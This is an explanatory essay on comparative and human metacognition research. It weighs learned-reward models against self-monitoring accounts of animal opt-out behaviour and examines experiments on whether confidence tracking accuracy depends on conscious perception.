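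The conclusion that the mice hallucinated requires all four premises, with the third changed. Premise 1 is that waiting varies with accuracy. Premise 2 is that a mouse waits a long time because it estimates that a tone was probably there. Premise 3 was about confidence that tracks accuracy, but on these trials the mouse is confident and wrong. The argument instead needs a premise about single trials, namely that a subject highly confident of having detected a tone has probably had an experience like hearing one. Premise 4 extends this from people to mice.

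The altered third premise isn't always true even of people. Someone who knows that a tone comes on nine trials out of ten can be confident that there was one without having heard anything. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* raises a related problem with rewards. A person may decide that someone called her name in a noisy subway station partly because she wants it to be true. A choice can therefore be biased without reflecting a real percept, so experimenters need further reports. Waiting time is one such report, but it can have the same bias. If a mouse got more water for choosing "tone" than "no tone", it might choose "tone" more often and wait longer for the water, even if what it heard hadn't changed.

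The results in people and the drug effects give premise 4 some support, since ketamine and haloperidol each change hallucinations in people in the same direction as false alarms in mice. But the drugs could have these effects in a mouse that heard nothing, if dopamine raised its estimate of the probability that a tone had played. This possibility matters less for testing antipsychotic drugs, because a treatment that corrects the estimate in mice might also stop hallucinations in people, whatever the mice experience.

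## Explanations that need no self-monitoring

According to premise 2, an animal's bets, refusals or waiting times depend on an internal estimate of being right. But a monkey could decline hard trials, as people do when they feel unsure, without estimating its own performance. It might have learned only that boxes of a certain density seldom bring food and that the third response, declining the trial, spares it a wait.

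### Hampton's four explanations

*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) sorts the possible causes of such behaviour into four classes: cues in the environment, cues in the animal's own behaviour, competition between responses, and introspection.

Natua, the dolphin who declined tones close to 2,100 hertz, could have relied on a cue in the environment, since those tones seldom earned him fish. Hampton suggests raising all the tones, so that the dolphin has to tell 3,100 hertz from anything lower. If he monitors his own uncertainty, he should immediately start declining tones just below 3,100 hertz, but if he has only learned about particular tones, he will have to learn again which ones to decline.

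Animals can also learn from their own behaviour. They often waver or respond slowly when they don't know the answer, and slow answers bring fewer rewards. In Kornell and colleagues' betting experiment, the monkeys took longer over wrong answers and bet less after slow ones, so they could have based their bets on how quickly they had answered.

Competition between responses matters when the animal can answer or opt out at the same moment. Suppose an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes. A monkey that saw where the food went reaches straight for the right tube. If it didn't see, it has no particular tube to reach for, so it is more likely to do something else, such as bend down and look inside. It can do this without noticing that it doesn't know where the food is. If this explanation is right, better food should make animals reach sooner and look less. But Subias and colleagues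 report that apes looked more when the food was better, even when they had seen where it was, though they may just enjoy looking at good food.

Introspection, in Hampton's sense, means using information that only the animal has, such as the strength of a memory. It could be as simple as detecting that a memory is present without knowing what it is a memory of. Hampton adds that it might not require consciousness, and that researchers can probably infer it only by ruling out the other explanations. He judges some of the main experiments as follows:

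| Experiment | Cues in the environment | The animal's own behaviour | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys looking for food in tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats judging the length of noises | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys betting on their answers | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys choosing before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

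Only the last experiment makes introspection the most likely explanation, and Hampton accepts that explanation only tentatively. The monkeys might instead have recognised from their posture or general arousal whether they were attentive. But they also declined tests when no picture had appeared, so for this alternative to hold, the picture itself would have had to trigger the attentive state.

It is unclear whether an animal's use of its own hesitation as a cue is an alternative to metacognition or a form of it. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that others can see an animal waver, but only the animal can feel itself wavering. People's signs of uncertainty also contribute to the confidence they report. If a person who thinks "that took me a long time, so I'm probably wrong" is using metacognition, it seems unfair to disqualify a monkey for using the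 same cue.

### A model that learns only rewards

In 2008, J. David Smith and his colleagues, who had run the dolphin and pixel experiments, tested whether learned rewards could explain results like their own. One of their models was based on Foote and Crystal's rat experiment. In it, an animal learns to answer "short" to the shortest noise and "long" to the longest. The value of each answer falls exponentially as a noise sounds less like the one the animal learned it from. Opting out has the same modest value for every noise, and the animal makes whichever response has the highest value.

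The same rule works for boxes of pixels. Suppose the boxes have nine levels of density. The value of answering "sparse" is 100 at level 1 and halves with each level up, the value of answering "dense" is 100 at level 9 and halves with each level down, and opting out is always worth 15.

| How dense the box looks | Value of "sparse" | Value of "dense" | Value of opting out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
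| 1 | 100 | 0.4 | 15 | "Sparse" |
| 2 | 50 | 0.8 | 15 | "Sparse" |
| 3 | 25 | 1.6 | 15 | "Sparse" |
| 4 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 15 | Opt out |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 15 | Opt out |
| 6 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 15 | Opt out |
| 7 | 1.6 | 25 | 15 | "Dense" |
| 8 | 0.8 | 50 | 15 | "Dense" |
| 9 | 0.4 | 100 | 15 | "Dense" |

The animal opts out only near the boundary, although it never asks how likely it is to be right.

The model can also explain why animals are more accurate on the trials they choose to take. Identical stimuli don't always look the same to a noisy nervous system, so an animal that reacts only to a stimulus can still respond to them differently. The accuracy advantage looked like strong evidence of self-monitoring because such an animal was expected to treat identical stimuli alike. Suppose a box at level 4 looks equally often like level 2, 4 or 6. On forced trials, the animal correctly answers "sparse"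 in the first two cases and wrongly answers "dense" in the third, so it is right 67% of the time. When it can opt out, it answers only if the box looks like level 2, and is always right.

The same explanation could also account for Kiani and Shadlen's results with replayed dots. Replaying the dots rules out that the monkey attached values to the dots on the screen, but it could still have attached values to its noisy impression of them.

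Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, reach a similar model from an analysis of payoffs. They apply it to Foote and Crystal's rats. If a noise seems to last x seconds, the value of answering "short" is

$$P(\text{short} \mid x) \times A^c$$

where A is the number of pellets for a correct answer and c describes the rat's attitude to risk. When c is below 1, each extra pellet matters less than the one before.

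This explains why those rats declined tests at all, even though guessing earned as many pellets on average. The best-fitting value of c was 0.46, which makes the three pellets for declining worth 73% as much as the six for a right answer. A rat should then decline whenever its chance of being right is below 73%. The simulated rats declined more of the hard tests and were more accurate on the tests they took. They showed this gain in accuracy at every level of difficulty, whereas the real rats showed it only on the hardest tests, so the simulated rats looked even better at self-monitoring.

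Jozefowiez and colleagues say their model contains no metacognition, but its formula includes confidence as decision researchers define it. The term P(short | x) is the probability that the noise was short, which is also the probability that the answer "short" is correct.

A rat could still behave as the model predicts without separately estimating that probability. If it is right 75% of the time when a noise sounds a certain way, answering earns it 4.5 pellets on average. It could learn this average without representing its 75% chance of being right. To support premise 2, an experiment needs to show that the animal can combine an estimate of how likely it is to be right with rewards of different sizes.

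Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues in which monkeys earned tokens for judging density correctly and lost all their accumulated tokens if they were wrong. Before answering, they could cash out their tokens, but this meant a wait, and they still had to answer afterwards. They cashed out mostly when they were uncertain, and Proust concludes that they took into account both the difficulty of the trial and the risk to their tokens.

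A single stored value for each density can't explain such a combination, because the best decision about the same box changes when the monkey has more to lose. The monkeys could instead have learned a separate value for each density at each number of tokens, but that would have taken much more learning.

### Taking away rewards and feedback

Smith's group recommended removing the rewards and feedback that such models rely on. They had already removed the reward for opting out in an experiment published in 2006. Monkeys judged whether a display held more or fewer dots than a central number, which changed every day and never appeared on the screen. Opting out only brought the next trial, yet the monkeys used it to decline the hard ones. Without a reward for opting out, rats in an experiment by Smith and Schull didn't selectively decline difficult trials, which suggests that the pellets for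 declining were important to Foote and Crystal's result.

Jozefowiez and colleagues objected to this recommendation, including in a follow-up, *Reinforcement and Metacognition*. They point out that an animal that gains nothing by declining should always guess, so one that ignores an unrewarded opt-out may still know when it is guessing.

They are right about failures, but a success is less conclusive than it looks. An opt-out that earns no food can still be valuable because it prevents a time-out. Smith's group modelled animals that learned to avoid answers that often led to errors, and the model reproduced the usual pattern without any reward for opting out. The 15 in the worked example could equally represent avoiding a wait.

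Delaying the feedback makes it harder to learn the values. In another 2006 experiment, Smith and colleagues gave a monkey its food and time-outs only after it had completed a block of trials, and in scrambled order, so it couldn't tell which answer had earned which outcome. The monkey still opted out selectively, but not in the pattern its reward history would predict.

The boundary between sparse and dense was at level 21. The monkey opted out equally often at level 12, where 92% of its answers were correct, and at level 20, where only 22% were. An animal that opted out to avoid errors should have done so far more often at level 20. This monkey seems to have put the boundary too low and been unsure on either side of it.

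This is good evidence against a simple tally of past rewards, though only one monkey showed the pattern. A model based on similarity can still explain it. If the value of "dense" falls off more slowly than the value of "sparse", the two values become equal at a lower density, and the opt-outs shift there too. Smith's group acknowledged that an uneven memory for rewards might have this effect, but thought it would be hard to justify assuming one in an animal that had failed to learn where the rewards were.

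*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith, 2010) extended the method to new tasks. People and monkeys got feedback only in summary form, after each block of trials, and both still declined the hardest trials. The researchers suggested that the monkeys had used a "higher-level, decisional process of cognitive monitoring", which need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness.

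Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied with simulations of reinforcement learning, in which an animal adjusts the value of a response according to the reward that follows. The simulated animals reproduced the main results. This is possible because an animal that has had immediate feedback on easy boxes doesn't need any on the hard ones. In the worked example, the values at levels 4 to 6 come entirely from the boxes at the two ends.

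Delayed feedback therefore rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. It prevents an animal from learning directly about the hard stimuli, but the animal can still respond to them based on how closely they resemble the easy ones.

### Memory tests and new tasks

Hampton's memory test is harder to explain with these models, because the monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it, when the picture was already gone. Jozefowiez and colleagues extended their model by treating a memory as an impression that gets noisier with time. At first, the simulated animals opted out more as the delay grew, but then less again after very long delays, when noise often made a vague memory seem clearly to favour one answer. This did not match Hampton's monkeys, which declined more after long delays.

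The researchers corrected this by letting the simulated animals learn separate values for each delay. This version also suggests why pigeons decline more tests after longer delays but aren't more accurate on the tests they choose. They may pay attention to the delay and ignore the memory. A lack of metacognition alone doesn't explain the increase in declined tests.

But when the delay stays the same, the animal in the model can choose the tests it is more likely to pass only by responding to its own memory. Hampton says his monkeys did the same, using what he calls private information. Jozefowiez and colleagues treat a memory as another stimulus that an animal can attach a value to. Both sides therefore agree that the monkey's choice depends on the state of its memory, but disagree about whether to call that metacognition.

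The difference matters more when an animal moves to a new task. An animal that has learned values for densities has no values for memories, but one that monitors its own certainty can do so in both tasks. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys transferred their betting from perception to memory immediately, and Jozefowiez and colleagues admit that their model may have difficulty explaining this. They reply that the failure of one model doesn't establish that the monkeys have metacognition, any more than an unexplained detail of molecular biology establishes intelligent design, and they ask for a working model of metacognition that explains the results better.

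That request is reasonable, but the transfer is still evidence that monkeys monitor their certainty, because we would expect it if they do and would not expect it if they only learn the value of particular stimuli.

Response speed is the main remaining alternative explanation, because slow answers tend to be wrong in both tasks. In 2015, Basile, Hampton and colleagues tested several such cues in a computerised memory task and found no evidence that monkeys relied on their own behaviour, their posture or competition between responses. Reaction times also did not explain the bets of two other monkeys, which reported visual decisions by moving their eyes.

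Some transfers are less informative. In an experiment by Washburn, Smith and Shields, monkeys got six trials with each new pair of shapes and could ask for a hint about which shape was correct. They asked most on the first trial, when they couldn't know the answer. An animal that relies on learned values should do this too, because neither new shape has acquired any value yet and the hint is the best option.

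A result from rats has a similar problem. Foote (2010) let rats hear a noise again before classifying it. On difficult noises, the rats were more accurate when they had to repeat the noise than when they chose to, as if they chose to repeat it when they were doing badly. Foote's simulation without metacognition didn't predict this. But a rat would produce the same pattern if it combined both hearings and chose to repeat a noise whenever the first hearing was unclear. Foote and Crystal also described their results with this method as mixed.

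### When two explanations fit equally well

Smith and his colleagues had helped to introduce these models, but they later argued that researchers were treating a good fit as proof. They illustrated the problem with a macaque that completed about 3,000 density trials. A learned-value model with two adjustable numbers came within 1.9 percentage points of the monkey's response rates on average. They then fitted a model, also with two adjustable numbers, in which the monkey opts out whenever its impression falls between two confidence cut-offs, and it came within 1.4 points.

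When fitted to the learned-value model's predictions, the confidence model differed from that model by only 0.13 points. The worked example shows why they are hard to tell apart. Setting the value of opting out at 15 has the same effect as putting cut-offs between levels 3 and 4 and between levels 6 and 7. The animal's choices can't show which description is correct, so neither model gains support from fitting them.

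Smith's group also argued that people's and monkeys' results produce almost identical graphs, so it would be simpler to explain both in the same way. Jozefowiez and colleagues agree that the similarity matters, but draw the opposite conclusion, that if learned values explain the monkeys' behaviour, they may explain ours too. People say they opted out because they felt unsure, which is a reason to favour Smith's interpretation for people, but the graphs fit both interpretations equally well.

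A better approach is to find something that affects opting out but not ordinary answers. In 2013, Smith and colleagues had macaques make the density judgments while doing a second task that took up some of their working memory, the short-term store that people use for reasoning and planning. The second task impaired the monkeys' use of the opt-out far more than their "sparse" and "dense" answers. If all three responses were learned reactions to how a box looked, the extra task should have affected them about equally.

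A learned-value model can reproduce this result. If the value of opting out falls from 15 to 10 in the worked example, the animal opts out only at level 5, and if it falls to 5, the animal never opts out. But the model doesn't explain why having to remember something else should lower that value. The result makes sense if the monkey needs working memory to monitor its uncertainty. Opting out may also just be a less automatic response, so the result is better evidence that opting out takes mental effort than of what the effort is for.

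### Degrees of belief

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with Smith's group that simple association doesn't explain the primate results, but he doubts that monkeys think about their own minds. He distinguishes executive control, which is the deliberate direction of thought and action, from metarepresentation, which is representing a mental state as a mental state. The memory-load experiment supports executive control, but a monkey might need working memory to weigh its options even if it has no thoughts about its own thoughts.

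Carruthers holds that beliefs and desires come in different strengths, and that an animal acts on them by assessing risk. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a monkey, a wrong one is worth −0.8, and opting out is worth 0.3. If the monkey is 95% sure that a box is dense, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91, so it should answer. If it is 55% sure, answering is worth 0.55 − 0.36 = 0.19, so it should opt out. It needs only a weak belief about the box, just as someone who thinks there is a 55% chance of rain can take a coat without thinking about her own mind.

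Anxiety and curiosity might also play a part. A monkey that doesn't know which tube holds the food may feel curious and look, without recognising that it is ignorant. According to Proust, Carruthers calls this attitude "basic questioning" and considers it a desire for information that doesn't require a concept of knowledge.

This explanation fits the evidence much better than stored rewards do. A monkey can have beliefs of different strengths in any task and combine them with whatever is at stake, including a pile of tokens. It is hard to think of an opt-out experiment that would rule this out. But it doesn't threaten premise 2 the way learned rewards do, because a monkey that is 55% sure a box is dense is, in effect, estimating a 55% chance that "dense" is the right answer.

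Experiments that disrupt the brain are a stronger challenge to Carruthers's view. When researchers impaired parts of the prefrontal cortex, monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at judging their memories. Subias and colleagues take this as support for a form of metacognition, because the monkeys knew the answer but behaved as if they didn't. If the strength of a belief directly determined both the answer and the bet, damaging one without the other should be difficult. Carruthers could reply that the impairment changed how the monkeys weighed the risk, but not the belief itself.

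### Certainty in a simple decision circuit

Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco argue that a simple mechanism for estimating difficulty can produce the folded-X pattern, in which easier stimuli raise confidence after correct choices and lower it after errors.

Because the evidence behind most errors falls close to the boundary, any quantity that increases with distance from the boundary will show a folded X. The higher of the two values in the worked example is one such quantity. Another is the difference in activity between two groups of neurons that compete to determine a choice. If a third group received a steady input, it could win whenever neither of the other two was clearly more active, and the animal would opt out. This circuit wouldn't need a separate process to inspect the decision.

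Proust argues that the recordings from Kepecs's rats rule out an explanation in terms of reward, because the neurons responded differently to correct and incorrect choices about the same mixture. But the neurons could have been signalling the value of the rat's *impression* of the mixture, which also differs between correct and incorrect choices.

When Lak and colleagues silenced rats' orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but how long they waited for water was less closely related to whether they had chosen correctly. The waiting must therefore have depended on a stage beyond the choice itself, which the folded X can't show. That stage might have used an estimate of how likely the choice was to be right, or it might have predicted water from the rat's impression of the odour. The second possibility is serious because the orbitofrontal cortex helps to predict rewards.

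### Monitoring without thinking about the mind

Proust defends a position between Carruthers and those who think animals know their own minds. In her view, animals have procedural metacognition, which means they monitor and control activities such as remembering without representing them as mental. They do this through feelings of certainty or uncertainty, which arise from cues such as how quickly and easily an answer comes.

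An animal can learn how reliable these cues are. If answers that come easily usually turn out to be right, it can trust the next one that comes easily, even in a new task. The animal is still learning from rewards, but it is learning about its own processing instead of a particular box or tone. This would explain why monkeys can transfer their betting to new tasks, and why they bet differently on pictures of different contrast even when their accuracy is the same.

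Young children provide some of the best evidence that self-monitoring doesn't require thoughts about the mind. In a study by Paulus, Proust and Sodian, children of about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then rated their confidence in their answers on a row of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces when they had answered correctly. In another study, three-year-olds skipped trials sensibly, and how well they did so was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs. The lack of a correlation is weak evidence by itself, but the difference between where the children looked and how they rated their confidence suggests that they had information about their accuracy that they couldn't yet report.

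Carruthers objects that this makes metacognition trivial, because it would then include processes that happen all the time. For example, the brain constantly monitors the body's movements and gives more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the moment. Proust replies that these processes run automatically within parts of the brain, whereas metacognition belongs to the whole animal, concerns activities such as remembering or learning, and works through feelings that the animal can act on or ignore. Proust takes these feelings to be conscious, but opting out of a trial doesn't show that an animal feels anything.

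Proust suspects that if Carruthers explained how an animal detects that it lacks information, his "basic questioning" would turn out to be procedural metacognition. This seems likely, because on both accounts a graded signal of certainty guides what the animal does, and the animal doesn't need to think "I don't know".

Learned values explain the results of the dolphin's tone test, the monkeys' density test and the rats' noise test about as well as a self-monitoring signal does, so these experiments give premise 2 little support. The case is stronger for rhesus monkeys that choose before a memory test, carry their bets into a new task, or cash out when they have many tokens to lose. Learned values can explain each of these results only with an extra assumption, such as attention to the delay, to response speed or to the number of tokens. A single estimate of how likely the monkey is to be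 right explains all three, and also fits the effect of memory load. The best explanation is therefore that rhesus monkeys use such an estimate, as premise 2 requires. This supports procedural metacognition, but not the claim that monkeys represent their certainty as a state of their own minds.

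## Experiments on whether confidence needs conscious perception

A rhesus monkey could estimate how likely it is to be right without having any conscious experience. But if Premise 3 is true, confidence tracks accuracy well only, or mainly, when the information behind a decision is conscious, so confidence that tracks accuracy well would be evidence of consciousness. Researchers have to test this premise on people, because people can say what they saw. If it is true, people's confidence should track their accuracy less well when they report not seeing the stimulus.

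### Why accuracy has to match

People usually get more answers right when they see the stimulus, and stronger evidence makes errors easier to recognise. They could therefore be better at judging whether their answers are right for seen stimuli than for unseen ones, even if awareness had no effect on their confidence.

Analysing only correct answers doesn't make seen and unseen stimuli comparable, even though accuracy is then 100% in both conditions. *Confidence Tracks Consciousness* (Morales and Lau) explains why. Suppose people are right about 95% of the stimuli they see and 60% of those they don't, and that every answer comes from either knowledge or a coin flip. Lucky guesses then make up about 5% of the correct answers about seen stimuli, but two-thirds of those about unseen stimuli. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales,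 Chiang and Lau, 2015) discusses the same problem in brain imaging.

Experimenters therefore have to adjust the stimuli until accuracy is the same in both conditions. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham did this in 2006 with carefully timed masks. Volunteers identified the target equally well in both conditions but reported seeing it more often in one. If premise 3 is true, confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones less well in the condition where people report seeing the target less often.

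### GY's two visual fields

In *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, Persaud, Davidson and colleagues tested GY, the blindsight patient who had bet badly on faint stimuli in 2007. They showed him low-contrast targets on his normal left side and high-contrast targets on his blind right side, so that he was equally accurate on both.

After saying where a target was, GY chose how the trial would pay. According to Morales and Lau, he could bet on his answer, winning 50 cents if he was right and losing 50 cents if he was wrong, or take a coin flip with the same stakes. Because the possible win and loss are the same either way, a dislike of losing shouldn't affect the choice. If p is his chance of being right, S the stake and λ his loss aversion, betting on the answer is better than the coin flip by

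$$\left[pS-\lambda(1-p)S\right]-\left[\tfrac{1}{2}S-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda S\right]=(1+\lambda)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)S$$

This is positive whenever p is above one half, however large λ is.

GY's bets tracked his accuracy on both sides, but far less well on the blind side. Michel adds that GY was willing to bet on his blind-side answers, so he wasn't just being cautious there. This is the strongest evidence for premise 3 from a single experiment, because neither easier stimuli nor loss aversion can explain the difference. It supports the "mainly" version, though, because GY's blind-side bets were still better than chance.

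Some awareness on the blind side could explain why. Certain blindsight patients say they "feel" a change, such as movement, without a normal visual experience of it. David Rosenthal, the higher-order theorist, considers this a kind of thought rather than perception. Morales and Lau reply that the feeling would presumably go away if the patients closed their eyes, and that it could be conscious even if it isn't visual. If GY had such feelings, his blind-side bets may have depended on faint awareness, but if he didn't, unconscious information can guide bets to some extent.

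GY's brain damage also complicates the comparison. Signals from his blind side have to bypass most of the primary visual cortex, and the remaining routes may carry enough information to locate a target but deliver little of it to the regions that compute confidence. If so, his bets would be poor whether or not he was aware of the target. Rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex also chose well and bet badly, even though the experimenters had not made the odours harder to perceive.

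Brain scans of GY are inconclusive. His prefrontal and parietal cortex responded more to targets on his normal side, even though those targets were fainter. Persaud and colleagues suggest that this activity may reflect the better self-judgment that comes with awareness. But we would also expect this difference if signals from his blind side reached these regions less well.

### Hidden motion and unnoticed targets

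Healthy people don't have this complication. In 2014, Alexandra Vlassova and colleagues showed volunteers conspicuous coloured dots in one eye and grey dots in the other. The coloured dots kept the volunteers from consciously seeing the grey ones, and they did no better than chance at saying whether the hidden dots were moving together. The volunteers then judged which way visible grey dots were moving.

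The volunteers were more accurate when the hidden dots had moved in the same direction as the visible ones. But their confidence didn't change (Medical Xpress, 2014), and Michel notes that their meta-d′ stayed the same too. Suppose hidden motion raises d′ from 1 to 1.2 while meta-d′ stays at 0.8. The M-ratio then falls from 0.8 to 0.67, because the volunteer makes better decisions without becoming better at judging them.

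Michel calls this a central piece of evidence for premise 3. But he distinguishes between what a person perceives and what only her visual system registers, and by that distinction the volunteers didn't perceive the hidden motion; only their visual systems registered it. The experiment therefore shows that some unconscious information improves decisions without affecting confidence, but not how well people would judge a decision that rested entirely on unconscious perception.

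The hidden dots also came before the visible ones, so they may have nudged the volunteers towards one answer without adding to the evidence they used for confidence. Someone whose hand is already moving towards "left" will answer "left" more often, so she will be right more often when the visible dots move left. If her confidence depends only on how clear the visible dots were, it won't change. The result would then show which evidence volunteers use for confidence, but not whether the evidence they left out was conscious.

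Ordinary detection tasks also test whether confidence depends on experience. If it does, people who answer that nothing was there should be bad at telling whether they are right, because they presumably have no experience of a target whether they missed one or there was none. Michel cites several studies in which people judged the accuracy of their "absent" answers less well than that of their "present" ones. An exception is targets missed through inattention, presumably because people can notice that their attention had wandered.

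But an unconscious detector could produce the same asymmetry. If a target's effect on the detector varies a lot from trial to trial, it will sometimes be close to zero. Very weak evidence will then be a poor sign that the target was absent, although very strong evidence will still be a good sign that it was present. As a result, it will be harder to tell whether the detector's "absent" answers are correct than whether its "present" answers are.

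### Detecting errors about unseen digits

The main evidence against premise 3 comes from *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection* (Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2013). On most trials, a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a mask of letters followed 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. On one-sixth of trials, only the mask appeared. Participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then whether they had seen it, and finally whether their first answer was correct.

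There were two experiments, with 13 participants in each analysis. In the first, participants heard an unpleasant sound if they took longer than 550 milliseconds to judge the digit. Their answers about digits they reported not seeing were no better than chance, but they could tell better than chance whether those answers were right. In the second experiment, which had less time pressure, participants did better than chance both at judging unseen digits and at telling whether their answers were right. At the mask delays of 33 and 50 milliseconds, participants judged 66% of their correct answers about unseen digits to be right in the first experiment and 73% in the second.

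Timing can explain how participants who answer at chance could still judge better than chance which of their answers were right. Suppose that on one unseen trial in ten, evidence about the digit arrives just after the participant has answered. Her answer was a guess, so it will be right half the time, but she can now tell whether it was. If she guesses whether her answers were right on the other nine trials, she will judge 55% of all her answers correctly on average.

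Brain recordings suggested that people detect errors differently when they have seen the digit. About a tenth of a second after a mistake, the brain normally produces an electrical response called the error-related negativity. Charles and colleagues found this response only when participants reported seeing the digit. They proposed that one mechanism consciously evaluates the individual answer, while another unconsciously and statistically estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If they are correct, at least a weak form of confidence doesn't need conscious perception.

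Michel offers another explanation. A participant answers in a hurry, reports that she didn't see the digit because she isn't sure what she saw, and then has time to change her mind. She may use "error" to report this change. She may also have seen the digit slightly on some of the trials she called unseen. Michel predicts that much of the effect would disappear if people gave their answer and confidence at the same time, with "guess" as the lowest rating.

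The change of mind explains how a participant can be better at judging her answers than at giving them. It isn't enough to defend premise 3, because the late evidence still concerns a digit she reported not seeing. Michel also needs the second part of his explanation, that participants were too cautious in saying "seen".

Some evidence supports this. Participants reported a digit on only 3% or 4% of the trials without one, which shows that they set a high standard for "seen". The experimenters excluded anyone who made this mistake on more than 10% of such trials, which would tend to leave cautious people in the sample, but they also excluded people who reported seeing fewer than 15% of the digits at the 50-millisecond delay.

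Other parts of the data are harder for Michel to explain. He says that the effect largely decreased when time pressure was lower. The statistics are consistent with this for digits people saw, but for unseen digits the advantage of meta-d′ over d′ was about as reliable in the second experiment as in the first. At the shortest delay, participants in the first experiment couldn't distinguish a masked digit from a mask alone, yet their meta-d′ on unseen trials was above zero. A high standard for saying "seen" can't easily explain that, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.032) and didn't recur in the second experiment.

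The same research group later found evidence closer to premise 3. Charles (2014) could use brain recordings to decode whether an answer was right only when participants consciously saw the digit. The paper suggested that explicit error detection requires a conscious representation of the correct response. But Stanislas Dehaene, who worked on the original study, still lists error detection among the things the brain can do unconsciously (Dehaene, 2026).

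A similar effect appears in learning. *Blind Insight* reports an artificial grammar task with 450 participants in which people's confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when their accuracy was no better than chance. However, the task tested knowledge of rules, and participants could see the letter strings. A person might consciously find one string more familiar than another without using that feeling properly to classify it.

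### Good judgment on trials called unseen

In three experiments reported in *On the independence of visual awareness and metacognition*, Jachs, Blanco and colleagues (2015) had people judge which way a striped patch tilted, then rate both their awareness of it and their confidence. People's decisions were much more accurate when they reported awareness, but Michel reports that awareness had no significant effect on meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy, in two of the experiments and a small effect in the third.

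Michel blames the instructions. Jachs and colleagues told people to use the whole confidence scale separately for trials they called aware and trials they called unaware. A person who had seen the tilt fairly well might therefore press "guess" because she had seen it even better on other aware trials. On an unaware trial, she might press "sure" about a tilt she had seen poorly, because she had seen it even less well on other unaware trials. Michel thinks this could have made her confidence look artificially poor on aware trials and artificially good on unaware ones.

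This is a good reason not to compare average confidence between the two kinds of trial, because "sure" meant something different in each, but it is a weaker reply to the main finding. Metacognitive sensitivity depends on whether a person gives higher ratings to her right answers than to her wrong ones. Spreading her ratings across the scale on unseen trials can't produce that pattern unless she has some information about which ones she got right. The instructions may have led her to use information that she would otherwise have hidden by pressing "guess" every time.

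The way the experimenters divided the trials is a more serious problem. Suppose there are four equally common levels of evidence, on which a person is right 55%, 65%, 85% and 95% of the time, and she always knows which level she has. Across all trials, the area under her type 2 curve is 0.73. If she says "seen" at the top two levels and "unseen" at the bottom two, the area is 0.64 for seen trials and 0.55 for unseen trials. Her judgment looks worse in both groups because her reports have already separated the trials with stronger evidence from those with weaker evidence, so her accuracy varies less within each group. Her confidence also still predicts her accuracy better than chance on unseen trials, even though her reports and her confidence come from the same evidence.

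Michel repeats a more extreme example of the same mistake, from the psychologist Thomas Schmidt. If people report seeing an unchanging stimulus on 95% of trials, they can clearly see it. Yet an experimenter who analyses only the other 5% will describe the results as unconscious perception.

So Charles's and Jachs's results don't refute premise 3, but Michel's replies don't fully explain those results. To settle the question, experimenters would need a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on how readily people say "seen".

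### Betting against a blank

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tried to compare confidence in a way that didn't depend on how cautious participants were. Each trial had two intervals, one with a faint, masked patch of stripes and the other with only the mask. Participants judged the tilt of the stripes in both intervals, then bet on the answer they felt more confident about. They had to choose one of the two answers every time, so even cautious participants couldn't decline to bet.

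If people can perceive the tilt of the stripes without any awareness of it, they should judge it correctly more often than chance but bet equally often on the interval with the stripes and the blank one, because both answers would feel like guesses. Nine people each completed 2,600 trials, and three of them also did a second version with feedback. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the stripes more often than chance.

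When people judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the right interval only 69% of the time. But Peters and Lau found the same kind of gap even in a mathematical model that uses its evidence perfectly. Judging the tilt involves the noise in only one interval, while betting requires comparing two noisy intervals, and the blank one sometimes happens to produce evidence that looks like a clear tilt.

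Participants seem to have been judging the tilt rather than just picking the interval that seemed to contain something. If they had just picked that interval, they should have bet on the one with the stripes more often as the contrast rose, even when they got the tilt wrong. But they bet on their wrong answers about half the time at every level of accuracy. In a control experiment, Peters and Lau asked which interval looked more visible and got much the same pattern.

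The data don't rule out a small amount of unconscious perception. Peters and Lau imitated it by adding noise to the model's bets. Even the most noise they tried lowered the average share of variation that the model explained only from 56.5% to 53.9%, and a little noise improved the fit for three of the twelve data sets. Reviewers of an earlier version of *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, whose comments were published with the paper, had wanted more participants because the crucial result involved people who were barely above chance, at about 51% correct.

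Later work hasn't produced a clear counterexample. Amerio, Peters and Cleeremans (2024) showed people tiny offsets between lines, using masks or exposures as short as 1 to 3 milliseconds, and measured visibility with a similar bias-free method. They found some behavioural signs of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence. Jimenez (2025) compares research on unconscious perception to the labour of Sisyphus. In an informal survey by Peters and Lau, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% thought nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

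If healthy people are at least dimly aware of whatever they can discriminate, then good confidence on the "unseen" trials of Charles and Jachs isn't evidence against premise 3, because those trials probably included faint experiences. But healthy people then couldn't provide good evidence for the premise either, because they would have no unconscious perception whose effect on confidence we could measure. Direct evidence would have to come mostly from blindsight, and therefore from very few people.

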